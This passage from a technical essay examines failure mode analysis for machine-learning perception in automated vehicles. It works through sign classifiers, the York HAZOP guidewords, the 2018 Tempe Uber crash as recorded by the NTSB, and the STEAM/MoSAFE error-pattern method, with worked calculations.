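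Campean and colleagues dropped a failure mode, "exceeding function", that would have separated the two. A speed limit is a number as well as a category, so a reading can be too high or too low. Of the 132 confusions, 66 are too high and 66 are too low. If analysts kept "exceeding function" for speed limits and added a mode for values that are too low, they would have two rows with different effects. They could also record the size of the error in km/h, which would distinguish reading 30 as 80 (an error of 50) from reading 70 as 80 (an error of 10).

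This doesn't help with signs that have no numerical order, such as "stop" and "no entry". For these, analysts need to know what the car would do after each confusion. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) takes a sign classifier's error statistics, links each reading to the action it would trigger, and assigns a penalty to the result. It then calculates the conditional value-at-risk, the average penalty in the worst few per cent of cases.

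Suppose two classifiers each misread 2 signs in 100. The first makes only the error of reading 70 as 80, which has a penalty of 1, and the second makes only the error of reading 30 as 80, which has a penalty of 50. Both are 98 per cent accurate, but the average penalty in the worst 2 per cent of cases is 1 for the first and 50 for the second. Liu and colleagues also calculate a running total as the car approaches a sign, because the sign becomes easier to read.

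### Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis

In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki had built an FMEA around confusions of this kind, called Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis. Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, present it as one of a family of methods, with other versions for continuous quantities and object detection. The family therefore divides functions by type of output, as Campean and colleagues later did, but it also covers the effects of failures.

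Analysts first arrange the classes in a hierarchy. In Czarnecki's small example, "any" divides into background and foreground, and foreground divides into pedestrian and cyclist. The broader classes represent uncertainty. A network might give a probability of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.45 for cyclist and 0.07 for background, and analysts can't write a worksheet row for every such combination. Calling the output "pedestrian or cyclist" reduces the possibilities to a list they can go through.

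The choice of classes also affects safety. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) derives classes from legal, safety and perception requirements, but its categories are justified by argument and still need validation in driving. For speed signs, a useful broad class might be "30 or 80", since the two look alike from a distance. A car that receives this output can keep to the lower speed until it is close enough to tell which it is.

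The analysts then pair every true class with every possible output in a table called a confusion matrix. Czarnecki's hierarchy has three true classes and five possible outputs, which makes 15 pairs. Three are exactly right. Five are under-classifications, where the output is true but vague, such as a pedestrian reported as "pedestrian or cyclist". The other seven are misclassifications, such as a pedestrian reported as road or a shop mannequin reported as a pedestrian. Because the list comes from the hierarchy, analysts don't have to think of each error themselves, and each error fits in only one place.

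The third step brings in the driving policy, the rules by which the car chooses an action from what it perceives. For each pair, the analysts compare the action the car would take with the action it would take if it had perceived the object correctly. They rate the difference in terms of added risk and lost progress. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives the risk part as

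incurred severity = S(action taken) − S(action under correct perception)

where S is the severity of the worst harm the action could cause. A pedestrian recognised as a pedestrian scores zero. A pedestrian taken for a cyclist probably scores above zero if the car drives less cautiously around cyclists. If the policy treats the two alike, the score is zero and the confusion needs no control. Stopping for the mannequin mainly costs progress.

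The case study follows the same order. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki set out a class hierarchy for road users, a perception module and a driving policy. They rated departures from the policy by their effect on safety and progress, and then rated the classification cases in the confusion matrix. Starting with the departures probably saves work, because many confusions lead to the same departure. Most of the 66 confusions in which a speed limit is read as a higher one would make the car accelerate when it should not, and the analysts could rate that departure once for each band of excess speed.

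This describes effects much better than a row marked "wrong value", but it makes the worksheet specific to one version of the planner. If an update lets the car pass closer to cyclists, the severity of mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist changes, even though the perception software has not. The 2021 review adds that the people testing perception may not have access to the planner's policy. It also notes that the published method does not yet handle uncertainty about where an object is or whether it exists, and that a valid risk calculation would need to include how often each scene occurs on real roads.

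Later work depends less on a particular planner. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* replaces the policy with general rules for which actions are safe. A misperception is irrelevant to safety if it leaves the set of safe actions unchanged. In an example for a car following its lane, the hierarchy serves as a specification. The distinction between a blocked and a clear lane matters most and has to meet a level of 10⁻⁹, while the finer distinction between a vehicle ahead and a stationary obstacle only has to meet 10⁻⁴.

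*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) likewise counts only hazardous misperceptions, so a missed vehicle may be counted if it is close to the car and ignored if it is far away. Its misperception patterns can also include how often an error recurs, which matters more for braking than for reading signs.

The approach does not seem to have become common practice. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) wrote that hazards from the limitations of neural networks in driving "have not been systematically studied so far". This gives the work from Waterloo too little credit, but they would probably not have written it if car makers routinely published analyses of this kind.

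### Degradation without wear

Campean and colleagues dropped the failure mode "degraded function" for categorical outputs because a single answer is either right or wrong. But a classifier's accuracy over many signs can still decline, for example from 98% one year to 93% the next. Each error is a wrong value, so the decline is visible only in the error rate.

Frozen weights do not wear out, so something around the classifier must have changed. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) identifies the factors that make learned perception uncertain, including how well the training examples cover real situations and how reliably people labelled them. Czarnecki lists seven factors in the lecture slides, the last being differences between development and use conditions, such as a miscalibrated camera, insects on a lidar sensor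 or a new shape of car. For a sign classifier, the paint on a sign could fade, the road authority could introduce a new electronic sign, or a garage could replace the windscreen and leave the camera at a slightly different angle.

A classifier's overall error rate can rise because the mix of signs changes, even if each sign looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier misreads 1 per cent of signs showing a limit of 50 and 5 per cent of signs showing a limit of 20. If 90 per cent of the signs on its roads show 50 and the rest show 20, it misreads 1.4 per cent overall. If towns then lower their limits until the two signs are equally common, it misreads 3 per cent. An analyst who recorded only the overall rate would see that it had more than doubled and wrongly conclude that the classifier had become worse at reading signs.

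A car can also apply the wrong speed limit after crossing a border. A British 50 sign means 50 miles per hour, or about 80 km/h, while a German one means 50 km/h. A classifier that reports "50" is right in both countries, but a cruise control that applies the British unit in Germany will drive at about 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In the worksheet, this failure belongs with the function that converts a sign into a speed, which is ordinary software that an engineer can correct.

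The row for degradation should therefore name a rate, a condition and a threshold, such as "fewer than 97 per cent of 30 signs read correctly at 50 metres in rain". Its controls depend on what has changed. Camera faults can go in an FMEA of the camera, as in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020). For changes in the signs, the manufacturer needs new labelled images from the road, because a confident misreading looks the same as a correct reading from inside the car. Retraining may fix errors on the new signs but change those on the old ones, so each update needs a new confusion matrix.

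Another control is a monitor that warns when conditions have made perception less reliable. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes experiments on two driving models under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor light and sensor failures. A separate model learned to predict how much the risk would rise. Predictors trained on severe conditions also worked reliably in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones, so a team that tests its monitor only in light fog should not rely on it in heavy fog.

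### Stop signs with tolerances

None of these lists of failure modes specifies how many errors are too many, but a worked example published by BSI, the British standards body, does. In that example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, to a traffic sign detector. The scope is almost the reverse of the lane centring study's, because Hawkins covers errors that come from what the model has learned and assumes that someone else has dealt with hardware failures.

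Hawkins names three errors for stop signs and gives each a requirement.

| Error | Requirement | Nearest mode in Campean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | Detect the sign correctly in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres | No function |
| False sign | Report no sign in more than 99 per cent of frames where none exists | Unintended function |
| Misplaced sign | Locate the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | Exceeding or partial function |

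The second requirement is ambiguously worded, so the table gives its likely meaning. The figures come from the vehicle's needs. An analysis of the whole car sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then account for how many signs the car will encounter, how many frames the camera captures of each, and how much distance the car needs to stop in bad conditions. An FMEA row could take its tolerance directly from these requirements.

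The requirements apply to single frames, so they are less strict than they seem. At 30 frames a second, a false report in 1 per cent of frames would occur about every three seconds if the errors were independent. The decision-making software has to combine several frames before the car acts.

The list has no separate entry for confusions. If the detector reads a stop sign as a give way sign, that counts as a missed stop sign, and if it reads an advertising board as a stop sign, that counts as a false one. This is simple for one type of sign, but it doesn't record which sign the detector reported instead, which matters in Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis. A car that reads a stop sign as "give way" will at least slow down, but it may not if it reads the sign as a speed limit of 80.

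Hawkins then merges the three requirements into one score, the mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. A detector that misses more signs can therefore still reach the threshold if it raises fewer false alarms. Hawkins says developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements.

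That will be hardest for position. The score measures fit by intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away appears 9.4 pixels wide in the camera image. If the detector's box is one pixel too small in both width and height, the intersection over union is still about 0.8, which would count as a match under many common rules. But if the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign almost 10 metres too far away, when the tolerance is 1.2 metres.

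The model also has to reach 0.90 across a range of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data must include samples of every viable combination. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, taken on German roads. One image of every type in every combination would require 74,304 images, although some combinations cannot occur. The developers fill gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and check a random sample of the AI-generated ones. The measured error rate in heavy rain therefore depends partly on how realistic the synthetic rain is.

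For fog, the developers add haze to images in steps until the score falls below the requirement. The selected model stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This sets a measurable limit for "degraded function" in a classifier whose weights never change. Before the car can use that limit on the road, engineers have to work out how many metres of visibility correspond to a haze level of 0.5.

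## Lane keeping by camera and the 2018 Tempe crash

A sign reader only has to identify one object, but a car that steers by camera needs a description of where the road goes, what is on it and how those things are moving. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) of the University of York adapted the guidewords of HAZOP to find errors in such descriptions. Their method covers errors by trained networks as well as sensor faults, including causes that the 2018 lane centring study left out.

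A self-driving system can be divided into four elements that sense, understand, decide and act. Sensing and understanding produce a world model, a current description of the system's surroundings and its own condition. The deciding element has to rely on this model because it has nothing to check it against. If the model omits a person in the road, the car may hit that person even if the decision software has no faults.

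Molloy and McDermid call a dangerous mismatch of this kind a "hazardous internal system state". It arises when the system's model of its environment or of itself differs significantly from the real world. They include "significantly" because every world model is slightly wrong, since sensors have limited resolution and their data takes time to arrive and process. At 100 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the car nearly 3 metres from where the model places it. The definition gives no figure for a significant difference, so analysts have to set one for each function and driving situation.

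### Ten guidewords for a scene

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a simplified version of HAZOP for software, dates from the 1990s. Analysts using it assume that the data passing between programs is simple, such as a single number, so they ask little more than whether a value exists and is correct. Molloy and McDermid considered this too simple for camera images, which are "rich and complex", so they went back to the eleven guidewords of the original HAZOP from the chemical industry.

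They dropped "before" and "after" because they cared about what the world model contains, not the order in which the system found it. They adapted the meanings of the other nine to perception and added "intermittent".

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant element of the scene | False negative |
| More | Identifies more elements than are relevant | Several false positives |
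| Less | Identifies fewer elements than are relevant | Several false negatives |
| As well as | Identifies an element that is not there | False positive |
| Part of | Fails to identify an element that is there | False negative |
| Other than, or instead | Puts an element in the wrong class, such as a pedestrian taken for a static object | Wrong value |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong, such as a pedestrian moving away who seems to approach | Wrong value |
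| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safety requires, perhaps causing a needless response | Timing |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | Timing |
| Intermittent | Finds an element in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class | Change over time |

In the table, "more" and "less" refer to the number of objects, but Molloy and McDermid also apply them to measurements. A camera can report a bend as tighter or gentler than it is, and each error gets its own row.

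The guidewords are less good at distinguishing between errors. In two of the paper's examples, a Tesla's screen showed a crossing truck where there was only a cloud formation, and a Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light. Molloy and McDermid label the first error "as well as" and the second an incorrect classification. Both cars mistook something in the sky for an object on the road, so either label would suit either error. The choice could affect the remedy, because an analyst who treats the error as a phantom object may ask for a radar check, while one who treats it as a wrong class may ask for more pictures of the moon in the training data.

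### From a deviation to a requirement

An automated lane keeping system controls both steering and speed to keep a car in its lane. Molloy and McDermid break it down into simpler functions, including lane centring, adaptive cruise control (which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front) and forward collision warning. They apply the guidewords to each piece of information a function uses. For each deviation, they record the hazard, the consequences on three kinds of road and the credible causes. They then write a derived safety requirement intended to make the cause less likely or the consequences less serious.

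The analysis of camera-based lane centring covers six kinds of information, such as the lane markings and the curve ahead, in 26 rows. The published tables leave out the requirements, and the text discusses only three, all for functions that use radar. The table below shows one camera row and two radar rows. The requirement in the camera column is an illustration.

| | Curve ahead (camera) | Distance to the vehicle in front (radar) | Collision warning (radar) |
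|---|---|---|---|
| Guideword | Less | Reverse | Not |
| Deviation | Camera function reports the curve as gentler than it is | Radar function reports a negative distance | Driver gets no warning |
| Hazard | Car enters the bend too fast and may leave the road | Car speeds up when it should slow down | Car hits the vehicle in front |
| Causes | Camera fault, wrong interpretation of the image, value out of range, conflict with stored data | Radar fault, wrong interpretation of the radar data, value out of range | Missing or intermittent data on speed, distance or acceleration |
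| Requirement | Never report a bend with a radius below 257 metres as wider than that to a car doing 100 km/h | Detect and reject impossible values | Sensors diagnose their own failures or check each other |

The figure of 257 metres follows from the physics of cornering. A car's sideways acceleration in a bend is

a = v² / r

where v is its speed and r is the radius of the bend. Molloy and McDermid use a limit of 3 m/s² for normal driving, from a UN regulation on automated steering. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, a car reaches that limit in a bend with a radius of 257 metres. If the real radius is 200 metres and the camera function reports 300, the car expects 2.6 m/s² and gets 3.9. A complete requirement would also state how far ahead the report has to be right, so that the car has room to slow down.

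The radar requirement for impossible values is easy to meet, because a forward-facing sensor can't detect a vehicle behind it, so any such reading is an error. Molloy and McDermid defend such obvious checks with the example of a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it did not respond to "impossible" values. But a range check can't catch a camera function that reports a bend as slightly gentler than it is, because the reported value is still possible.

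Becker and colleagues listed no causes involving light, weather or the road surface for the two steering hazards. In the York analysis of lane centring, 14 of the 26 rows include environmental factors, such as obscured lane markings, and all 26 include "incorrect interpretation of camera data". A learned error belongs under that heading, but the heading records only that the network got the image wrong, which the analyst already knew from the deviation.

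Molloy and McDermid do suggest requirements that could reduce such errors. Developers could change the network's architecture, the training data, or the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). One of their examples is geometric illusions, in which the arrangement of lines makes a length or distance look wrong. Researchers have shown that networks like those in cars are susceptible to these illusions, much as people are. Molloy and McDermid suggest training on more scenes without straight lines and right angles, and adding sensors that measure distance directly. A team could do either without knowing which part of the network causes the error.

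None of the lane centring rows uses the guidewords "early" or "late", although both are on the list. Like the 2018 study, the analysis therefore has no row for a correct lane position that arrives half a second late.

The tables for emergency braking also contradict each other on the effect of overestimating the distance. The distance measurement table lists it as braking too early, while the braking command table correctly lists it as braking too late. Simulation would probably have revealed the mistake, as it revealed wrong predictions about the electric bicycle.

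Molloy and McDermid acknowledge several limitations:

- They analyse one type of sensor at a time, while real cars combine several. They leave common failures, which affect several sensors or tasks at once, for later work.
- The same deviation can have different effects when a car is pulling away and when it is holding its speed, so the tables need another column for the operating mode.
- They worked at a general level without a particular design, and a full analysis could produce an unmanageable number of combinations.
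- Competent designers might find many of the problems anyway. Molloy and McDermid reply that such malfunctions still reach cars on the road.

The paper does not test whether teams find more hazards with the new guidewords than with the old ones. At the time, its authors had begun trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building.

The method has since become part of a larger process at York. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) use the modified HAZOP to turn a system's safety requirements into requirements for its perception. A separate stage, which may include a conventional FMEA, deals with the effects of missed objects and wrong classes. York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) still includes that stage.

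### When a detector reports nothing

Five of the ten guidewords describe either false negatives, where the system misses an object ("no", "less" and "part of"), or false positives, where it detects one that isn't there ("more" and "as well as"). Molloy and McDermid accept that these guidewords overlap and may eventually be reduced to the two types of error, but for now they would keep "more" and "less" because a system may miscount several objects of the same kind, such as lane lines.

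They also accept that "intermittent" could count as a special case of "no". They listed it separately because in known malfunctions a system had detected an object, lost it and detected it again, and they wanted analysts to consider such cases explicitly.

Treating every false negative as a loss makes "no" cover two events that need different controls. In the York definition, "no" means that the system missed an object, but in the York tables it often means that a value never arrived.

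A detector might send the car's planner a list of the pedestrians in each image. The list is empty when the road is empty, but also when the detector misses the only person in view.

| Event | What the planner receives | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The road is empty | An empty list, on time | There is no problem |
| The detector misses a pedestrian | An empty list, on time | Another type of sensor, or a later image |
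| The detector's software crashes | Nothing | A time limit on the next message |
| The camera keeps sending an old image | A list on time, but about the past | Time stamps on the images |

If the pedestrian detector crashes, the failure is easy to notice as long as the planner treats missing messages as a fault. If the planner instead interprets them as "no pedestrians", a detectable failure can cause it to miss a person. Each message should therefore state whether the detector processed a fresh image, so that the planner can distinguish a broken detector from an empty road. The planner still cannot tell when a working detector has missed a pedestrian.

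A failure to detect lane markings is easier to notice than a failure to detect a pedestrian. The York scenario for lane centring starts on a marked road, so if the system finds no markings, it reports the failure to the driver. A planner can't treat finding no pedestrian as a failure in the same way, because there is often no pedestrian to find.

Whether an error is a loss or a commission also depends on how engineers word the function. If the function is "detect pedestrians", missing a person is a loss. If it is "find road that is clear to drive on", the same error is a commission, because the system reports clear road where someone is standing. A worksheet that contains both functions may count one error twice, so the team should link the two rows.

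Molloy and McDermid separately describe objects that a system detects but can't classify, and then ignores. Such an object is missing for the planner even though the sensors detected it, so more sensitive sensors would not help. A better control is to make the planner treat an unknown object as something that could move into the car's path.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records in detail how the system classified her.

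The car carried lidar, radar and cameras, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its previously detected locations and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the system normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

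Two of the system's rules proved important. The system assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its new path.

The table gives the classes and predicted paths from the NTSB's record, with the York guideword that best fits each class.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Guideword |
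|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None | Other than |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stays still | No close fit |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | Other than, intermittent |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Other than |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and following the left lane | Intermittent |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | Other than, intermittent |
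| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Other than |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Intermittent |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Other than, intermittent, and late for the collision warning |

Some of these labels are debatable. "Other" is vague but not false, so it resembles the under-classifications of Salay, Angus and Czarnecki more than a wrong class. "Bicycle" is partly correct because the pedestrian was pushing one, and an analyst could label it "part of" because the system found the bicycle and missed the person. The predicted paths are harder to label. She was walking across the road, and the system expected her to stand still or travel along it. "Reverse" covers a change of sign but not a direction that is off by 90 degrees, so "other than" is the only label left.

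Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate "late", wrongly stating that the system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle and recognized that something was in the car's path. They also write that the system at one point predicted motion along the left-turn lanes, but the NTSB's record gives the left through lane, next to the car.

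With this correction, the worksheet should pair the function "identify pedestrians" with the guideword "no" or "other than". "Late" fits only the function "recognise a collision course". An engineer who applied "late" to pedestrian identification might try to extend the sensors' range, even though radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

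### Why no single row predicts the crash

The system kept changing the pedestrian's class and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it repeatedly treated a person who had been crossing the road for seconds as a new object. The errors in the table would not necessarily have been fatal on their own. If the system had settled on one class, even a wrong one, it would have kept the earlier positions, which showed her moving sideways. It could also have predicted her path despite the class changes if it had kept those positions.

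Discarding the history was only part of the problem. The system kept classifying her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for most of that time it still expected her to follow the left lane. The assumption that bicycles follow lanes probably outweighed the short history. The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong prediction: the system could not identify her as a pedestrian, it dropped her history when the class changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

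An analyst using the York tables would probably have written the wrong effect for "intermittent". Every "intermittent" row for lane centring lists erratic driving as the consequence. In Tempe, the car held a steady 44 to 45 mph while the classification switched back and forth, so the car's behaviour gave the operator no sign of trouble.

A row for path prediction comes closest to describing the crash. Its failure mode would be "predicts that a moving person will stay still", and one of its causes would be "a change of class removes the person's earlier positions". Engineers could trace this cause without understanding the classifier, because the rule that removed those positions was a design choice they could read and change. They could also test it by randomly switching the class in a recorded track of someone crossing a road and checking whether the predicted path stays sensible.

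Such a row needs a realistic occurrence rating. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained to expect them. The company therefore had evidence that the situation was common, even if it didn't know how often the classifier would fail in it.

The effect also depended on how the system handled emergencies, which it defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very rapid change in braking. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, needless manoeuvres. In FMEA terms, the delay was a control for commission that worsened the effects of a late or missed detection.

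The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if its maximum of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the collision. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car already could not stop in time within this limit when the delay began, because it was about 22 metres away and needed at least 27. Uber chose this limit, but according to the NTSB, the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. That would have stopped it in about 21 metres if full braking had begun at once. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in roughly 42 within its normal braking limits if the system had predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking.

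The car's remaining safeguards failed too. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. An analysis of the classifier alone would have missed both the disabled emergency braking and the operator's distraction. The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

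After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's safety systems on. Uber then simulated the crash with newer software and reported that the software would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, notes that the newer software included other changes, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself.

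## Braking for a stopped vehicle: when repeated errors become a failure

At Tempe, the switching between classes did harm because it lasted for seconds. Simpler errors build up in the same way. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped lorry, and its detector reports ten times a second. If the detector misses the lorry once, just as the car should start braking, the car covers 1.5 metres without slowing and then has to brake about 1 per cent harder to stop in the same place. If the detector misses the lorry every time, the car hits it. An FMEA row for "stopped vehicle not detected" covers both cases with the same severity.

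*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) proposes an error model and a method of analysis. The model, STEAM, describes how large errors are and how long or how often they occur. The method, MoSAFE, is for working out which of these errors can lead to a crash. Both extend ISO 21448, which gives engineers no way to specify a run of errors.

### Errors and patterns of errors

STEAM uses the ISO 26262 definition of an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. Missing a lorry once is therefore an error, but it is usually not a failure of the function "brake for a stopped vehicle", because the car still stops where it should. An analyst would call the same miss a failure if the row described the function as "detect stopped vehicles".

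Czarnecki and Kuwajima define two kinds of pattern:

- A hazardous behaviour pattern describes what the whole car does wrong, for how long and by how much, when this can cause harm in a given scenario. An example is "braking stops for at least 1.97 seconds in total during the approach".
- A hazardous error pattern describes the output of one module in the same way. An example is "the lorry is missing from at least 19 of the detector's 150 outputs".

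Each pattern covers many error sequences. The second example, for instance, covers both nineteen misses in a row and nineteen misses scattered over the whole approach.

The idea developed from the misperception patterns of Salay and colleagues, which pair a driving scenario with a set of errors, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of frames. A frame is one camera image or lidar scan with the detector's output for it. Salay and colleagues were trying to fill a gap in published safety arguments. One argument they discuss sets a limit on crashes per million miles and gives the percentage of images in which a network correctly identifies traffic lights, but doesn't show how that percentage affects the crash rate.

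STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the harm that missed braking would do and whether they affect what the sensors receive. The lorry's presence affects both, its colour affects only what the camera receives, and the grip of the road affects only the harm. Engineers need the conditions that affect harm to judge how severe a failure would be, and they add those that affect the sensors to estimate how often it will happen.

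### How much missed braking a car can make up for

In the main example, the car should stop 5 metres behind the stopped vehicle. At each moment, the driving policy calculates the braking it needs as

a = v² / (2 × (d − 5))

where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the vehicle in metres. The car begins to brake when a reaches a comfortable 1 m/s², and it can brake at 8 m/s² at most. A comfortable stop from 15 m/s takes 112.5 metres and 15 seconds, so the car should start braking 117.5 metres away. Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide those 15 seconds into 150 steps.

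They then interrupt the braking. To be cautious, they assume that a car that no longer detects the vehicle ahead speeds up at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s, as it might on an empty road. In one run, an interruption of 1.9 seconds raises the deceleration the car needs to stop in time from 1 to 2 m/s². After a later interruption of 2.1 seconds, the car can't stop in time even by braking at 8 m/s², and it hits the vehicle at 6 m/s.

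Those two interruptions last 4 seconds in total, but a single one of 2.39 seconds can cause an equally fast impact if it comes at the worst moment, late in the approach. When the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s, it is about 8.2 metres from the vehicle. If it then speeds up for 1.97 seconds, it reaches 4.5 m/s and covers 6.9 metres. The remaining 1.3 metres are just enough to stop at full braking, so any longer interruption causes a collision. An interruption of the same length at the start of the approach would raise the required braking to only about 1.4 m/s².

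Interruptions totaling less than 1.97 seconds therefore can't cause a collision in this scenario, whenever they occur. Czarnecki and Kuwajima round this limit down to 19 steps. They do the same for the four severity classes of ISO 26262, which range from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

| Severity class | Impact speed | Total interruption | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
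| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s | 23 |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s | 28 |
| S3 | Above 10.3 m/s | Above 3.57 s | 36 |

The last limit seems to contain an error. With the stated speeds and distances, an interruption of 3.37 seconds is already enough to cause an impact at 10.3 m/s, so S3 would start at 34 steps. The other limits agree with the equations.

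Czarnecki and Kuwajima state a theorem, without giving the proof, that one interruption at the worst moment is always at least as bad as several shorter ones with the same total length. The table therefore uses total time, and an engineer can determine the worst case without knowing when the interruptions occur.

Weak braking is much less dangerous than missing braking. If the car always brakes 14 per cent less than the formula requires, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. If it brakes at half the required level, as it would with a speed reading about 29 per cent too low, it overshoots by less than 2 metres and still stops short of the vehicle. Because the policy keeps recalculating, the car makes up for weak braking early on by braking harder later. Halved braking is therefore harmless in this scenario as long as the road has enough grip for hard braking at the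 end, although it would probably get a high severity rating in an ordinary worksheet.

### Working back to the detector

The next step is to find which errors inside the system could interrupt the braking. MoSAFE uses the weakest precondition, an idea from program verification. It is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees a particular result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use it to find every sequence of inputs that leads to a hazardous result, whereas programmers normally use it to find the inputs that lead to a correct one. They work backwards through the system one module at a time.

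The last module is the driving policy, which receives the distance to the vehicle from a tracker, a program that links detections from one frame to the next. When the tracker has no object to report, it sends the policy the sensor's maximum range instead. The formula then produces a value below 1 m/s², so the car stops braking. Each missing tracker output therefore causes one step without braking, and the hazardous error pattern for the tracker is the same as the behaviour pattern for the car, at least 19 of 150 steps.

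The tracker relies on the detector's output. If the detector misses an object that is already being tracked, the tracker retains the object for a fixed number of frames before dropping it, so some missed detections never affect the policy. Nineteen isolated misses would have no effect on the car, but a long unbroken run would. The exact set of hazardous sequences depends on how the misses are spaced and is hard to specify.

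Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace it with an over-approximation, a simpler and larger set that contains every sequence with at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames. Because the tracker can hide misses but never adds any, this set includes every sequence that could cause a collision, along with many that could not. Fewer than 19 misses therefore can't cause a collision in the modelled scenario.

The derivation stops at the detector, because nobody can work backwards through a neural network to describe all the images that would produce 19 misses. Engineers have to test the detector instead. They divide the expected conditions into groups, for example by type of vehicle, road layout and weather, and measure how often the pattern occurs in each group. The rate at which it will occur on the road is

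rate = P(pattern in one approach) × number of such approaches per kilometre

added up over all the groups. If the pattern occurs in 1 of 100,000 approaches, and the car makes one such approach every 10 kilometres, it will occur about once every million kilometres.

Unlike ISO 21448, the method does not ask engineers to identify triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be impossible for a neural network, because a miss may result from the background or a slight pattern of noise that nobody can describe. They also argue that it is unnecessary, since a low enough measured rate in every group supports the safety claim whatever the cause. They accept that knowing the cause would help engineers to correct the weakness. Without it, a team that finds too high a rate in fog has to guess which change to the training would help.

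MoSAFE records the whole chain in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The tree's entries are patterns instead of single events. The tree can also combine errors, which an ordinary FMEA handles poorly because it covers one failure mode at a time. For example, a run of misses that is harmless by itself may cause a collision if the car also underestimates its own speed. Engineers therefore have to calculate the limit on misses assuming the largest speed error they still regard as normal.

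### A check in simulation

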